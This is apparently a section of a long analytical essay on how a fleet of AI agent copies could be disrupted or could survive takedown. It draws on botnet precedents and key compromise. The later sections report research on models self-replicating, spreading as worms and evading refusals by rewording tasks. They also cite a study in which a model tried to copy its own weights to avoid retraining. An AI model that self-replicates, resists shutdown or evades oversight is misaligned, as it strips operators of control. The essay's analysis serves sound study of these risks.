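Theft is easier to repair in one way, because PTI would still have the old key and could use it to sign that key's revocation and perhaps to introduce a new one automatically. In the meantime, the thief could sign false root data, but to exploit it they would also have to deliver it to victims, for example by controlling their network connection. The emergency plan lists theft of the equipment under both loss and compromise, since a burglar who takes the devices may gain a key and leave PTI without one.

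### Whoever recognises the key can be a head too

Even if the freight company keeps its key safe in five places, a bank can refuse its valid signatures and a cloud host can close its account. In July, Hugging Face and Modal shut the agents out this way without finding a single copy.

| Who withdraws recognition | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Every copy on its machines | Copies running elsewhere |
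| Model provider | Every copy that runs through its service | Copies of a model that the company runs itself |
| Payment firm | Deposits and purchases | Bids that need no deposit |
| Certificate authority | Proof of identity to strangers | Links to partners who already hold the company's public key |

A certificate authority is an organisation that signs certificates stating that a given public key belongs to a given website. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Most authorities keep their main key offline and sign certificates with intermediate keys. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that someone who steals an intermediate key can impersonate any website, whereas a website's own key would only let them impersonate that site.

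In October 2026 a researcher called Wayne obtained eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. MK reports in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* that anyone could have recovered them in under a second. Wayne proved possession by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each key. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eMudhra also revoked them, but many other programs never check for revocations and kept trusting the keys until someone updated the software. So when someone captures a key, R depends on every party that accepts it, and some may keep accepting it for years after others have stopped.

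For an attacker, getting an issuer to act against the company may be much easier than finding 300 copies. A false fraud report to the bank might be enough, and a government could order the bank to freeze the account. The owner can appeal, so the effect may last only a few days, but that is long enough to do harm if an important deposit is due tomorrow. The company can reduce the risk by opening accounts with a second bank and a second cloud host before it needs them, although this also gives a thief two more places to try a stolen credential.

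Work on identity for AI agents tends to make them more dependent on issuers, mostly for good reasons. Each copy gets its own credential instead of sharing the company's key. The credential names the principal, limits what the copy may do and soon expires. If one copy misbehaves, the issuer can refuse to renew its credential while the other 299 keep working. Several proposals build on OAuth, an existing standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password.

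Choosing an expiry time involves much the same compromise as choosing k. Suppose credentials last an hour and each copy renews halfway through. If the issuer refuses to renew a copy's credentials, that copy can keep working for up to another half hour, which limits the damage it can do. But if an attacker disables the issuer for more than an hour, all 300 copies lose their credentials. If credentials lasted a week, the copies could get through an outage of several days, but a hijacked copy might keep its access for just as long. Revocation lists can shorten that access, but as with eMudhra, they help only if the bank or shipping line checks them.

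### When someone can calculate the key

All these precautions assume that nobody can work out the secret number from the public one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They described the flaws as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics chosen to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years ahead of their earlier schedules.

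Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up the same move. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256 signature system, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He inferred this from the NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for, which covers those curves but not RSA, an older and also widely used system. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended larger curves and RSA before anyone found a new attack.

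The day after Hurst wrote, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Users who visit a site that depends on one will then see a full-page warning. Garrett points out that Chrome will still trust authorities that use 2,048-bit RSA, which experts had considered weaker than P-256. That choice would be odd unless something had happened to P-256, so Valsorda's reading now looks more likely. Others advise more caution. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves has to migrate to other cryptography (Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

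Splitting a key does not protect against a flaw of this kind. In a 4-of-5 scheme a thief has to steal four shares, but someone who can calculate the secret from the public number needs none of them. There is no break-in to detect, and a forged order looks exactly like a real one. Requiring signatures from several different algorithms would help, because one mathematical discovery is unlikely to break them all. The company could also keep a record of every order it has signed and have the copies check large orders against it.

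Only a small group knows what an attack costs. If it is expensive, attackers will save it for keys that control a great deal, such as those of certificate authorities. This may be why Chrome is dropping P-256 for authorities first and still accepts it for individual websites. A freight company's key might be safe for a while because attacking it isn't worth the money.

Hardware makes some keys slow to replace. Many computers store their keys in a security chip, and Garrett says most of these chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. He doesn't know whether calculating a P-256 key costs more than that. If it does, a weak key in a chip is still safer than a strong one on an ordinary disk.

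The new standards could also have flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used a Claude model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. A company therefore needs to be able to change algorithms more than once.

Adding a stronger key isn't enough because, as Valsorda notes, signatures are secure only once nobody accepts the vulnerable keys. If the freight company issues a new key on Monday and 20 copies still accept the old one on Friday, an attacker who can forge the old signature can command those 20. The changeover is also risky because the copies will normally switch to a new key only on an order signed with the old one. Once attackers can forge that signature, they can order the copies to switch to the attackers' key. The company has to switch keys before that happens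 or install the new key on every machine by hand.

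## Is the set of weights the head?

With a new signing key, the freight company can prove again that its orders are genuine, but it still needs copies that can understand and act on them. That ability comes from the weights. People use "the weights" to mean at least four different things, and losing each has a different effect, even though the weights look like the one thing an attacker could destroy or change to affect all 300 copies at once.

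### Four things called "the weights"

The master file stores the original weights. A server reads it once, at startup, and then works from the weights in its own memory. If an attacker deletes the file during an auction, all 300 copies keep bidding, and an engineer with access to one of the servers could probably write the weights back to disk.

A company that lost its file of model weights would need the file only when it next had to start a server, and could then use a backup. The weights of a model used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) take up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in about 16 minutes. If nobody had a backup, training a replacement could take months, so the company would probably switch to a different model.

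The loaded weights are the numbers in memory that the servers use to run the agent. If they are lost, bidding stops at once. There may be far fewer sets of loaded weights than copies, because a server can load the weights once and handle many conversations in parallel. If the 300 copies run on six servers, an attacker has only six targets. With spare servers and a backup nearby, the company might need 20 minutes to load the weights again, so the six servers together are a head for an auction but not for the week-long campaign.

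Starting new copies requires the file, some free computers and permission to use them. Losing this ability has no immediate effect, but copies that crash can no longer be replaced. If each has a 10 per cent chance of crashing on any given day, only about 143 of the 300 will be left after a week. Carlini's compiler project depended on this ability even more, because it kept starting new sessions. Losing the ability makes no difference in a ten-second auction, but it can be a head for a long campaign, which makes it nearly the opposite of the orchestrator in this respect.

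All the copies share the same knowledge and behavioral tendencies. An attacker can't delete these on their own, but can change them with a corrupted update or exploit them by finding an input that every copy handles badly. Both attacks are closer to capture than to destruction, because the copies keep running.

### Can anyone recall a model?

It depends on who has the file. With a closed model, the provider keeps the weights and customers only send text to its servers. The provider can withdraw the model for everyone, and all 300 copies will stop. (Withdrawal can be slower inside the provider's own network, as OpenAI found in July.)

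Even so, this wouldn't necessarily end the freight company's campaign. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs, goals and description of itself can sit in external memory or in its context. A change of model therefore leaves most of them in place, although it can alter how the agent uses them. If the company has saved its plan and logs, it can connect them to another provider's model. Suppose this takes six hours, mostly for testing, because the new model may read "bid firmly but don't overpay" quite differently from the old one. The original provider's service is then a head for this afternoon's bidding but not for the week's.

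Anyone can download an open-weight model once its developer publishes the file. The developer can later take down the download page, but the copies stay on other people's disks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. The worm ran open-weight models on the computers it had taken over, and the paper calls a provider's controls, such as refusing service, "structurally irrelevant" to it. A closed model would be just as hard to recall if somebody stole its weights and passed them on.

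Public download sites also act as backups that nobody has to arrange. In some tests by Air and colleagues, an agent that had to install a model on a new machine noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested doing so.

The difference also affects repairs. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the provider can replace the model for every customer. A flaw in published weights stays in every copy whose owner doesn't install the new version, and some owners may prefer the old one. Air and colleagues note that further training can remove an open model's safety training, so anyone with the file can decide how their copies behave as well as how many to run.

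### Every copy can lead, and every copy has the same flaws

Any of the freight company's 300 copies can become the orchestrator if someone gives it the orchestrator's instructions and the plan, because they all have the same weights and are equally competent. An army that loses its general, by contrast, may have nobody else who can do the job.

Copies with the same weights aren't equally experienced, and this can matter a lot. In a recent Anthropic study, AI agents tried to install a model on unfamiliar devices. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, the success rate rose from 45 to as much as 84 per cent when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next. So although any copy could replace a leader, one with good notes would probably do much better.

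The drawback of identical weights is that copies are likely to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured this over 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Three copies of one model each judged the same teammate. If their errors had been independent, the chance that all three were wrong would have been one copy's error rate cubed. The actual rate was far higher.

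Part of the excess arose because some teammates were hard for any model to read. After adjusting for that and for each model's accuracy, the study found that three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were still all wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected. Chance alone would give a ratio between 0.90 and 1.12. Two smaller models showed no excess. Better models therefore don't necessarily make safer teams, because their remaining errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern between different models, with more overlap among accurate models and among those from the same developer.

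A simple model shows why this matters for a large group. Suppose each copy gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. On a share ρ of the questions all the copies give one common answer, and on the rest they answer independently. For 300 copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is then very nearly:

> ρ × 0.10

A wrong majority is practically impossible when ρ is zero, but it happens on about 3 per cent of questions when ρ is 0.3, and adding another 3,000 copies wouldn't reduce that. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) warns that agents built from the same model and prompt often share errors that can outweigh any benefit from combining their answers.

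Copies of a model often make the same errors even when they are given different roles. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested teams built from one model, in which an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic judged whether evidence supported a claim. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agents always went wrong on the same examples, and 0 that their errors were unrelated. The correlation between the advocate and the expert ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the six datasets. Between the advocate and the sceptic it ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, so telling a copy to be sceptical made it fairly independent on some datasets but almost useless as a check on others.

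Adding a second model would probably help, but it wouldn't solve the problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three different models to decide how prediction markets had turned out, and their errors still had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. The evidence the models retrieved was often ambiguous or misleading, and changing the weights would not correct that. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so counting providers may overstate how diverse a group is.

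Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared agents that answered separately with agents arranged in a chain or a debate, and found that communication often made them more likely to succeed or fail together. The effect was much stronger for factual questions than for arithmetic. In tests by Anthropic that Kovacs described in SecurityWeek, agents tended to drop information that only they had, even if it should have changed the result, when the rest of the group seemed to agree on something else. So if only one copy notices a false entry in the freight company's plan, the group may not correct it.

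*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Risks and Controls* predicts that correction would be even worse if all the agents ran on one model.

All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker who searches for an input that misleads every copy should do better than chance, and can search in private if the weights are public. If the company noticed and could filter out the input, the loss would be temporary and R would be the time this takes. Restarting the copies wouldn't help, because the new ones would have the same flaw.

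A bad update could do similar damage without any hostile input. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls that a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The affected computers belonged to thousands of unrelated organisations that had all installed the same update.

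The freight company could try a new version of the weights on ten copies before installing it on the other 290. Suppose a fault spoils 1 per cent of auctions and each of the ten takes part in 50. The chance of seeing at least one failure is:

> 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

But an attacker could train the model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and the trial probably wouldn't reveal it. The company should therefore also use signatures to check where the file came from, and keep the previous version so it can switch back quickly.

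### How close are models to copying themselves?

Normally, only the owner can start new copies, because the owner controls the computers. If a copy could get computers and start more copies without help, every running copy would be a possible source of new ones, and there would be no single place to remove that ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the surrounding program and everything needed to run them.

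Early tests examined the parts of this task separately. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, running them on new computers and staying there for a long time. They concluded that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat but could do many parts of the task. On 15 of the 20 types of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. These results are weak evidence that a model could do the whole task, since a model that completes each of eight independent steps 90 per cent of the time will complete all eight only 43 per cent of the time.

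In a test, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its software onto it, and get the replica to answer a question.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% |
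| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a replica in only about 7 per cent of all attempts. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently. Stronger models have come out since, so the success rates are probably higher now.

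In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt, with each new replica attacking the next target. If every step had the same 33 per cent chance of success as the first test, only about one chain in 27 would complete three steps without a retry.

A replicator can spread even if most of its attempts to copy itself fail. If a third of attempts succeed, a copy that makes four attempts before someone removes it leaves 1.3 new copies on average, and the population grows. If it has time for only two, it leaves 0.7 and the population shrinks. Defenders can therefore stop the growth by removing copies faster than the copies replace themselves. That could still be difficult, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder. Air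 and colleagues write that defenders would have to disable every copy, which is true if they want to be certain the replicator won't return.

Guan and colleagues tested spread on a larger scale, running 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their worm copied itself to about 20 of the machines on average and reached as many as seven generations. It might have continued after its original attacker had gone, because captured machines could do the computing for later copies. But the network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers didn't try to make the worm stealthy. Isolating machines, repairing flaws and withdrawing credentials would still have stopped it from spreading.

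The usual objection is that large models are too big to copy unnoticed. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself. Air and colleagues concede that few servers on the internet have suitable processors.

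Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reply that a replicator could use small models and cheap household devices. A model with nine billion parameters (its learned numbers) got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. In five runs, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines four times and seven of them once, according to 量子位. It was spreading a separate model with eight billion parameters, not copying itself.

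Such a replicator could be very slow. Zhou and Freeman also divided a 26-billion-parameter model by hand among 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a message of 200 words would take roughly twelve minutes. They expect a replicator on household devices to need days to double in number. If it took three days, a single survivor would need about 25 days to become 300 copies again:

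> log₂(300) × 3 ≈ 25

Destroying 299 of the 300 would therefore stop a week-long campaign that needed all of them, even though the population could eventually recover. The campaign would fail because the population was too small, not because it had lost a central component that served as its head.

Zhou and Freeman predicted that models with under 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might follow soon after. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to take over but also to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

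None of these experiments showed a model finding suitable targets on the open internet, getting past good defences and surviving there for months. None showed a leading closed model spreading its own weights either. Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

The researchers also told the models to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reports no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, although success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried to copy their weights in more contrived situations. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control test. The ability to self-replicate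 is therefore much better established than any general tendency to do so.

### What makes many copies one actor?

Where an attacker should look for the head depends partly on what counts as the same actor. One question is whether a group is still the same actor if 299 copies are gone and the one left rebuilds it. Another is whether two groups running from the same published weights are one actor or two.

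Derek Parfit discussed a human version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, both with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because they are two different people, and there seems to be no reason to pick one over the other. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, rather than identity. This continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to a later one, and one person can have it with two successors.

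If 300 copies start from the same weights and instructions, losing one just after the start makes almost no difference, because the other 299 continue everything it would have done. After a week, each copy has its own memories, and losing one can mean losing information no other copy has, such as a promise from a shipping line. On Parfit's view, the group needn't have a head. Its survival is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the lost copies' memory exists elsewhere.

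Philosophers have objected to the simplest view of what an AI is, which identifies it with its weights, because the weights aren't what we deal with. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a model, as an abstract set of numbers, doesn't change during a conversation and can produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Identifying an AI with the machine it runs on doesn't work well either, because different machines may handle successive parts of one conversation.

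In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates the idea with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart and keeps its contents even though computers around the world may store and update it. Chalmers calls his version the thread view. It allows the individual to continue when a service switches to another model mid-conversation. *Where is the Mind?* argues that such a switch produces a different individual, because a new model has taken over the text.

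Another candidate for the head is the persona, a character with a name, a manner and a set of commitments, which a description in the instructions can produce. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* notes that one model can support many personas, and that two agents with the same persona can build up different memories. A persona may also be far easier to move than the weights, since its description and memories might fit in a small text file that another model could use. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong post, suggests that each natural kind of AI identity corresponds to something that could try to replicate, and that personas can do so fairly faithfully.

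Models can also learn different answers to the question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to use "I" for their weights, the running instance, the whole model family, a goal or a set of preferences, to see whether this changes their behaviour. What a model calls "I" might well affect succession, since a copy that treats itself as one running instance may behave differently when told to hand over to another than a copy that treats all instances as itself. But what a copy has learned to call "I" doesn't determine whether 300 copies act together.

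Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company or a committee can be an agent in its own right if it forms views and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. This takes more than counting votes. Suppose three copies have to decide whether to book space on a ship, and the company's rule is to book only if the ship is reliable and the price is fair.

| | Is the ship reliable? | Is the price fair? | Book? |
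|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every copy is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for booking and a majority rejects booking. The group needs a procedure that prevents this inconsistency. It could vote only on the conditions and draw the conclusion from them, and then it would book the space even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. It could also vote only on the booking, and then it wouldn't book. An attacker who can change the procedure can therefore reverse the decision without changing any copy's judgments, so on this view the procedure is a possible head.

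### An actor made of two models

Now suppose the freight company runs 150 copies on one provider's model and 150 on another's. All 300 copies share a plan, a budget and a voting rule. The four views imply different numbers of actors and different targets for an attacker.

| What makes copies one actor | Likely head | The mixed fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Common weights | The weights, or the provider's service | Two actors |
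| A continuing conversation | The record of that conversation | 300 actors |
| A persona | The description and memories that produce it | One actor, if both models keep to the persona |
| A structure of joint decision | The procedure, and the messages it depends on | One actor |

Agents don't need the same weights to form one collective, and having the same weights isn't enough to make them one. The freight company's fleet runs on two models, but a shipping line that negotiates with it faces one opponent with one budget. The July swarm also contained agents on two models, which divided the work between them. If a competitor runs the same two models as the freight company, its copies don't become part of that company.

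The persona view has a similar problem, because both companies could describe their agents as polite and cautious negotiators. The conversation view is more useful when the target is a single copy, because it implies that the copy's record has to survive, not its hardware. But it doesn't explain how 300 conversations can make up one party to a dispute.

Joint decision fits the mixed fleet best and is also closest to how an opponent would experience the fleet. But it applies only loosely to groups like the July agents, which had conventions for vetoes and holds but no settled way to form a common view. We also can't use it to locate the head without knowing the decision procedure. If the orchestrator has the final say, it may be the head. If the copies vote, an attacker can try to stop the votes from arriving.

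The weights still matter to a group that decides by vote. Suppose the freight company runs 150 copies on each of two models, and its rule requires a majority of all 300, which is 151. If one provider withdraws its model, the remaining 150 copies can still work and communicate, but they are one vote short of a decision. Each model is therefore a head for joint decisions, since losing it stops them until the company replaces it. With three models and 100 copies on each, losing one would leave 200 copies, which is enough, provided the same flaw doesn't disable the other two.

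## Which strikes are feasible against each kind of head?

A head can be hard to hit. To disable it, an attacker has to find it, reach it, hit every instance in time, check that the strike worked, and keep the owner from replacing it during W, the period that matters. The table gives rough answers for a fleet like the freight company's.

| Head | Find it | Reach it | Hit every instance in time | Check that it worked | Prevent replacement |
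|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Easy for a known company, hard for an anonymous owner | Depends on guards and borders | Easy for one manager, hard for a whole board | Usually easy | Only until a deputy takes over |
| Orchestrator | Hard from outside, because it may look like any other copy | Through its host or network | Easy if there is only one | Hard, because a quiet fleet may just be waiting | Hard if the plan is saved elsewhere |
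| Shared plan | Fairly easy from inside, because every copy uses it | Requires access to the store | Hard if there are backups | Easy for deletion, hard for falsification | Hard if one backup survives |
| Signing keys | Holders may be known, but spares may not be | Hard if the shares are offline | Requires destroying n − k + 1 of n shares | Hard, because there may be a spare | Easy for a few days if banks are slow to register a new key |
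| Weights | Easy for both closed and published models | Through the provider if closed; one disk at a time if published | Easy if the provider cooperates, practically impossible if published | Practically impossible if published | Only until the owner switches to another model |

These are judgments, and a careful owner could change most of them. No row is easy in every column. The manager of a known company is easy to find, but her deputy may take over the same day. A single command could stop the orchestrator, but an outsider may not know which of the 301 processes it is, and a replacement can be running in 30 seconds.

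Confirming that a strike worked may be the most underrated step. When a fleet goes quiet, its copies may have stopped, moved to another host or begun waiting for instructions, and an outsider has no list of them to check. Even OpenAI needed ten days to account for its own model in July. An attacker who can't tell whether a strike worked may strike again, or choose a much broader strike in the first place.

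### One site, most sites or all of them

The difficulty of a strike depends on how many instances the attacker needs to hit. For a lone orchestrator, one is enough. To stop a fleet that decides by majority vote, the attacker must disable about half the voters, and to eliminate a set of weights permanently, the attacker must destroy every copy.

Suppose the freight company spreads its fleet over five sites, and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The attacker strikes at all five. The chances of disabling all of them, and of disabling at least three, are:

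> all five: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%
>
> at least three: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99%

Three hits stop joint decisions, because the two remaining sites aren't a majority of five. So the same attack is almost certain to stop the voting, but has a 41 per cent chance of leaving at least one site running.

With twenty sites, the chance of destroying them all drops to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and on average two survive. But the attacker needs only ten hits to deny a majority, since the remaining ten sites are one short of it. The chance of getting at least ten hits is above 99.999 per cent. Adding sites has made the fleet much harder to wipe out but no more likely to keep its majority.

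That changes if the sites are well defended. If the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each site, the chance of denying a majority is about 16 per cent with five sites and 5 per cent with twenty. Adding sites protects a majority only if each site is more likely to survive than to fall, so a company with weak sites should probably improve their defences before adding more sites.

These sums treat the strike as a single blow. In a longer campaign, the owner repairs sites while the attacker disables others, and the average number out of action is roughly:

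> sites down = sites disabled per day × days needed to restore each one

If the attacker disables two sites a day and the company restores each in six hours, an average of 0.5 sites are down at any time. Keeping three down would take about twelve successful attacks a day. An attacker who can manage one burst but not a sustained campaign is therefore better off with a short W, such as an auction.

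### When sites share a weakness

The 12 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the sites fail independently. But they may fail together, as the shares of a split key may, because they often use the same cloud host, power supplier, sign-in service or update system.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a chance s that a common weakness decides the result everywhere, so that the attack works at every site or at none. Otherwise the sites are independent, as before. Each site still has a 0.9 chance of falling, so only the link between them changes:

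| Attacker's aim | s = 0 (independent) | s = 0.5 | s = 1 (one common weakness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable all of 5 sites | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| Disable at least 3 of 5 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Disable all of 20 sites | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| Disable at least 10 of 20 | over 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

A common weakness helps an attacker who has to destroy every site, and it helps most when there are many sites. When s is 1, twenty sites are no harder to destroy than one. A common weakness slightly hurts an attacker who only needs to deny a majority, because that attack would almost certainly have succeeded against independent sites, but its success now depends on a single chance.

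Neither side is likely to know s. The company may rent from four cloud firms without realising that all four use the same sign-in service. An attacker may discover the connection first, or may base a plan on one that doesn't exist.

### What happened to botnets

The best evidence on attacking widely distributed software comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In the simplest design, every infected machine takes orders from a few central servers, so police can cut off the whole network by seizing those servers. Criminals therefore developed peer-to-peer botnets, in which the machines pass orders and software to each other.

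*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) examined how hard these networks were to map and disrupt, and counted their members in two ways. A crawler requested a list of neighbours from each machine it could reach, then contacted those neighbours. A sensor joined the network and waited for other machines to contact it. In one day, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in the larger of two botnets called Sality, while the sensor found 912,090. An attacker relying on the crawler would have missed more than 97 per cent of the targets.

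Most of the difference came from machines behind firewalls, which could contact other machines but couldn't accept connections from ones they hadn't contacted first. Counting addresses can also overcount machines, because one computer may use several addresses in a day. The membership also kept changing. The Zeus botnet gained up to 25,000 new infections in a day, so even a perfect list would soon have been out of date.

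Rossow and colleagues also tested ways to disrupt the networks. All the active botnets signed their commands, so defenders couldn't order the machines to remove the malware. The usual alternative is sinkholing, which changes the machines' lists of neighbours so that they talk only to a server the defenders control. It worked fairly easily on some botnets, but Sality and Zeus resisted it. As a backup, a Zeus machine that had received no update for a week would look for the network through a changing set of web addresses, so an attack on the peer-to-peer connections alone would soon wear off.

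A year later, police and companies attacked Zeus anyway. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, this version, known as GameOver Zeus, had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers. American courts authorised the government to redirect infected computers to substitute servers when they requested orders. Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike, whose researchers had worked on the 2013 study, were among the companies that helped. The domain registries Afilias and Neustar also helped, presumably because the backup channel used web addresses.

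By July 2014, all or nearly all of the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But infections had fallen by only 31 per cent. If the original estimate was right, between 345,000 and 690,000 computers still carried the malware, though the criminals could no longer command them.

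The people behind the botnet had also survived the takedown. Prosecutors charged an alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but couldn't arrest him because he was in Russia. On 10 July, about five weeks after the takedown, Krebs on Security (2014) reported an attempt to revive the botnet. Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* describes a new version, which had gone back to central servers and which a different botnet was spreading by email. The old network stayed under the defenders' control.

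R was five weeks for getting some version of the malware running again, but not for restoring the criminals' former capacity. Security Affairs reported that researchers found at least 12,353 addresses in the new botnet later that month, which is at most about 2.5 per cent of the old one's estimated size. The takedown therefore delayed large-scale theft for much longer than the quick return suggests.

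In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took down Emotet, a botnet that criminals hired to install other malware, by taking control of its servers from the inside. Emotet depended on several hundred servers around the world, some of them meant to help it survive a takedown, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

The investigators then put their own file on Emotet's servers, and the infected computers downloaded it as a routine update, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed. On 25 April a mass uninstall removed Emotet itself.

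The investigators had found about 1.6 million infected addresses. If these had been independent targets, even a 99.99 per cent chance of success on each would have left about 160 infected, and there would have been practically no chance of cleaning them all. The shared update system made near-complete removal feasible, as the last column of the table would predict.

Even so, Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown. Duncan recorded new infections on 15 November in *Emotet Returns* (2021). According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines it already controlled. The investigators had removed nearly every running copy of Emotet, but its operators remained, as did a separate botnet that could reinstall it.

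TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. In October 2020 a group of companies disabled 94 per cent of its core servers, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims over the next eleven months. It's unclear whether TrickBot recovered through the remaining 6 per cent or through new servers.

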